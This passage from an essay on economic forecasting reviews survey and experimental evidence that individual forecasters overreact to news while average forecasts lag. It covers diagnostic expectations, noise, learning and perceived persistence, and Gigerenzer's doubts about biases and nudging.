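In the first three rows, the average forecast underreacted to news while individual forecasters overreacted. In the last two rows, which cover unemployment and short-term interest rates, individuals underreacted too. The individual slope for inflation could easily be zero.

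Forecasters also differed. For most variables, 20% to 30% had a clearly negative slope and about 5% a clearly positive one. The rest had made too few forecasts to tell.

Some forecasters may exaggerate on purpose, because a bold forecast that comes true attracts clients. But members of the anonymous survey could not attract clients this way, and they overreacted too. In 2018, however, the economist Jeff Fuhrer found that individual members of the American survey, members of a similar European survey and ordinary consumers all revised their forecasts too little. He argued partly that forecasters move their forecasts towards the previous average. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for this, forecasters still overreacted to their own news, so both patterns may be present in the same data.

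### How the average can lag while individuals overshoot

Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, but it will be 4%. Each forecaster then gets a private clue. The clues are right on average, but each is so unreliable that a forecaster following Bayes' rule would move only a quarter of the way towards it. Forecasters who overreact move one and a half times as far.

| | Bayesian forecasters | Overreacting forecasters |
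|---|---|---|
| Forecast after a clue of 6% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Average growth after such clues | 3% | 3% |
| Average of everyone's forecasts when growth is 4% | 2.5% | 2.75% |

A forecaster who overreacts to a clue of 6% predicts half a point too high, yet the average forecast is 1.25 points too low. Hundreds of clues combined would be very reliable because their errors cancel out, but each forecaster has only one.

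Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, produced both patterns in an experiment with 124 students at the University of Osaka. For 40 rounds, the students forecast a number that varied around an average of 75, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. They knew exactly how the computer generated the number. In some groups the series had a persistence of 0.6, meaning that 60% of a number's distance from the average carried over to the next round, plus a random change. In the other groups nothing carried over. Half the students also got a private clue about each number before forecasting it.

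| | Slope for individuals | Slope for the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Private clues, persistence 0 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| Private clues, persistence 0.6 | −0.32 | 0.76 |
| No clues, persistence 0 | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| No clues, persistence 0.6 | −0.38 | −0.46 |

Individuals overreacted in all four groups, but the median forecast lagged only when people had different information. This supports Coibion and Gorodnichenko's explanation of why average forecasts adjust slowly. It also means that a slow average isn't evidence that individual forecasters are cautious.

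### Representativeness as a formula

Bordalo and colleagues explain individual overreaction with a theory called diagnostic expectations, which turns Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness into a formula. An outcome is representative of the latest news if the news has made it more probable than it was. People give such outcomes too much weight, even when they are still unlikely:

weight = correct probability × (correct probability ÷ probability without the news)^θ

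The weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%. If θ (theta) is zero, the person follows Bayes' rule, and a larger θ means more overreaction.

Suppose good news raises the chance of a boom from 5% to 10%, cuts the chance of a recession from 15% to 10%, and leaves the chance of ordinary growth at 80%. With θ = 0.5, a boom gets a weight of 10 × √2, or about 14, and a recession gets 10 × √(2/3), or about 8. After rescaling the weights to sum to 100%, the person puts a boom at 14% and a recession at 8%, although each has a 10% chance.

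When the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, the theory gives a simple rule for the forecast itself:

forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − rational forecast without the news)

Bordalo and colleagues estimate that θ is about 0.5 on average. If the news justifies raising a growth forecast from 2% to 3%, the forecaster raises it to 3.5%, and if the news justifies a cut to 1%, she cuts it to 0.5%. Over many years these excesses cancel out, so her average error is close to zero, as it was for most of the series apart from interest rates. Her overreaction therefore can't be detected by checking only her average error.

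The formula also partly answers Gigerenzer's complaint that representativeness is too vague to be wrong. It implies that people overreact less to news about a persistent series, because such news warrants a large response anyway, and the survey data show this pattern. With one value of θ for every series, the model accounts for about half of the differences in how slowly the average forecasts move. With a separate value for each series, it accounts for most of them, but a good fit is weaker evidence for a model with that many free parameters.

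The formula makes a riskier prediction, that people will not overreact at all to a series with no persistence. The latest number in such a series contains no information about the next one, so people have nothing to exaggerate.

### Forecasting a series with known persistence

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, tested this in a large experiment. Participants saw 40 numbers from a series with an average of zero, then made forecasts for another 40 rounds, seeing a new number each round. The persistence of the series varied between participants, from 0 to 1. The researchers measured how strongly each forecast followed the latest number. The table shows what their results imply for someone who has just seen the number 40.

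| True persistence | Persistence implied by the forecasts | Correct forecast | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | about 1 | 40 | about 40 |

People overreacted most when the latest number was no help in predicting the next, which contradicts diagnostic expectations, at least for such series. The students in Osaka made the same mistake. Students at MIT who understood this kind of series also overreacted, so ignorance of statistics alone doesn't explain it. Landier, Ma and Thesmar reported an earlier version of the task in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation* (2018) and found little evidence that people learned from experience, even though they could see from each new number how wrong they had been.

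Afrouzi and colleagues suggest that people judge where a series will settle from its latest number because that number is the easiest to think about, and looking further back takes effort. If so, directing their attention elsewhere should reduce the overreaction. It fell both when the screen showed a red line at zero and when people had to click on the number from ten rounds earlier before each forecast.

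### Forecasters who are still learning

Unlike the students in Osaka, professional forecasters do not know the rules that generate the numbers. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) argue that these forecasters may be good Bayesians who are still learning how the economy behaves.

Interest rates, for example, fell for most of the four decades after 1980, and forecasters kept predicting rates that were too high. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, the average forecast of the ten-year rate was almost half a percentage point too high. An economist looking back over the whole period can see a predictable error. But someone forecasting in 1990 could reasonably have expected rates to return to their old level, and needed many more years of data to learn that they would not. Farmer and colleagues simulated Bayesian learners in this position, and the simulations reproduced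 the main errors in average forecasts of interest rates and in the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth.

Roman Frydman and a colleague raise a related doubt in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors*, where they found that the slope for individual inflation forecasts changed over time. If the slope is negative in one decade and close to zero in the next, a forecaster who corrects for her past errors could make her forecasts worse.

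These are good reasons not to call every predictable error in a survey irrational. But they do not explain the experimental results, because the rule generating the series never changed and some participants knew exactly what it was. Farmer and colleagues' account also concerns average forecasts, so it does not explain why individuals overreact.

### Random slips

Part of the overreaction in surveys may be noise. Suppose a forecaster means to write 3% but writes 3.4%. The slip makes both her revision and her forecast 0.4 points too high, so an upward revision is followed by an outcome below the forecast. Enough random slips will produce a negative slope even if nobody overreacts.

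de Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, found that noise in financial analysts' forecasts grows strongly as they look further ahead. This growth alone can turn a positive slope into a negative one for distant forecasts. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, have developed a way to measure noise separately from bias, using the way in which individual forecasts move together.

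Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule out noise by using the revision of a forecast for one quarter to predict the error of a forecast for another. The slopes stayed negative. This test guards against a mistake in a single figure, but not against a passing mood that makes a forecaster too optimistic about every quarter.

The Osaka experiment has a similar weakness. With no clues and no persistence, the right forecast was 75 in every round, so every revision was a mistake. Forecasts scattered at random around 75 would have given a slope of −0.5, not far from the actual −0.68. Afrouzi and colleagues' measure is much better here because random slips do not follow the latest number. Such slips would give an implied persistence of 0, so they cannot explain the 0.45 that their experiment found. Noise may still explain some of the apparent overreaction in surveys.

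### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed in 2023 that people who are unsure how to work out an answer choose one closer to the middle. In their experiments, people who were less sure of themselves gave answers that varied less with the facts of the problem. Something similar may happen in Afrouzi's task, where people treated very different series as more alike than they were. The implied persistence rose only from 0.45 to about 1 as the true persistence rose from 0 to 1. But if people were moving towards the middle, they should also have underreacted to the most persistent series, and they did not. Asking people how sure they are of each forecast would test the idea more directly, since the least sure should make the largest errors.

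Sung (2021), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, models people as imprecise both in taking in new information and in remembering old information. Someone with an imprecise memory does well to rely more on new information, which looks like overreaction to anyone who has the full record. Imprecision in taking in new information makes the average forecast adjust more slowly. Like the sampling theories of judgement, this account treats the errors as a sensible response to mental limits, so Gigerenzer and his opponents could both accept it and still disagree about whether to call the person rational.

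### Seeing too much persistence

Duffy and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that people overestimate how persistent a series is. They compared each student's forecast for the current round with their forecast for the next. In the groups with clues, the students behaved as if persistence were 0.54 when it was 0, and 0.68 when it was 0.6. Of the 55 students with clues who overreacted, 44 overestimated persistence. Some also trusted their clues too much, but this cannot be the main cause of overreaction, because students without clues overreacted too.

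Stock-market investors may make the same mistake. In *Excess Persistence in Return Expectations*, Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus (2023) found that when investors expect high returns, they also expect returns to stay high for longer than their own later beliefs justify.

This explanation has two problems. Overestimating persistence should not have produced a negative slope when the true persistence was 0 and the students had clues, yet the slope was −0.31. Distant forecasts are also hard to explain this way. Someone who wrongly believes that 45% of a number's distance from the average carries over each round should expect almost none of it to remain after five rounds, so a number of 40 would lead them to forecast less than 1. But in Afrouzi's experiment, overreaction did not fade in this way when people forecast five or ten rounds ahead. Duffy and colleagues asked only about the current round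 and the next one, so their results cannot show whether overreaction fades in more distant forecasts.

In field data, analysts underreact to news about most firms' sales in the coming quarter. In a 2025 presentation, *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes*, de Silva and colleagues noted that researchers often find underreaction in short-term forecasts and overreaction in longer-term ones. They also pointed out that most theories assume a bell curve, while many real series produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve would. This makes it harder to know what a rational forecast would have been. No proposed explanation fits all the results so far. The finding that has survived the most checks is overreaction to the latest number in a simple series.

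### What do the errors cost?

Gigerenzer's main reason for doubting that such errors matter is a literature search he published with Arkes and Hertwig in 2016. More than a hundred of the studies they examined were about people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In theory, a trader could take all of these people's money by repeatedly charging them a little to swap one option for another. Gigerenzer reports that none of the studies found anyone who had lost money this way. He accepts that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none.

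Later work suggests that consistency and accuracy are connected. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) reported that people whose judgements about poker hands were more consistent also tended to be more accurate. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who did better on a set of decision problems, some of them about consistency, reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives. Neither result shows that inconsistency causes inaccuracy or bad outcomes, since careful people may do better at everything.

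The forecasting evidence concerns a different kind of mistake from inconsistency. A forecaster who thinks a series is more persistent than it is may never contradict herself, so a search for harm caused by inconsistency would miss her mistake. Gigerenzer also uses the term "bias bias" for errors that nobody can verify, but her errors can be measured against the outcome. His complaint about random error does apply to part of the survey evidence.

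Bordalo and colleagues' figures imply that someone who had known the slopes in advance could have reduced the squared error of the average forecast by about 30% for inflation, about 12% for unemployment, and about 5% for GDP in current prices. But nobody knew the slopes in advance, and the average can be slow to adjust even if each forecaster makes no mistake.

Individual overreaction can help a group. In the example with private clues, an overreacting forecaster's expected squared error is 8% larger than a Bayesian's, but the average forecast of a very large group of overreacting forecasters has an error 31% smaller than that of a group of Bayesians. Gigerenzer has pointed out more generally that individual departures from the rules may leave everyone better or worse off, depending on the circumstances.

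The harm could be much larger when people act on their forecasts. In *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that overreaction can account for booms and busts in share prices, credit and investment. Duffy and colleagues simulated how consumers respond to a lasting rise in productivity. Consumers who overestimated persistence increased their spending to a peak twice as high as Bayesian consumers did, and their spending took 12 years to settle instead of about five. These models show how a modest error could do serious harm, but they do not measure actual harm.

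It is also easy to blame a crisis on psychology when it had other causes. Gigerenzer's example is a Deutsche Bank research article that linked the 2008 financial crisis to 17 cognitive biases. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its conduct before the crisis.

### Steer people or teach them?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend nudges, which steer people towards better choices without forbidding the others, for example by enrolling workers in a pension plan that they are free to leave. Governments in Britain and the United States took up the approach. Thaler has said that "our ability to de-bias people is quite limited". Gigerenzer objects that the case for nudging depends on biases being harmful and hard to correct, and he would rather teach people to handle risks themselves. By his account, a unit in the German chancellery has worked this way since 2015. He is right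 that people can learn to solve the textbook problems, and even a short course made real forecasters slightly more accurate. But people learned little from experience in the forecasting task, while a red line on the screen helped at once. Some nudges would also be useful even if biases were easy to correct, since a worker who understands pensions may still never fill in the form. Governments can also improve how information is presented and teach people at the same time, as Feufel and colleagues recommend for medical tests.
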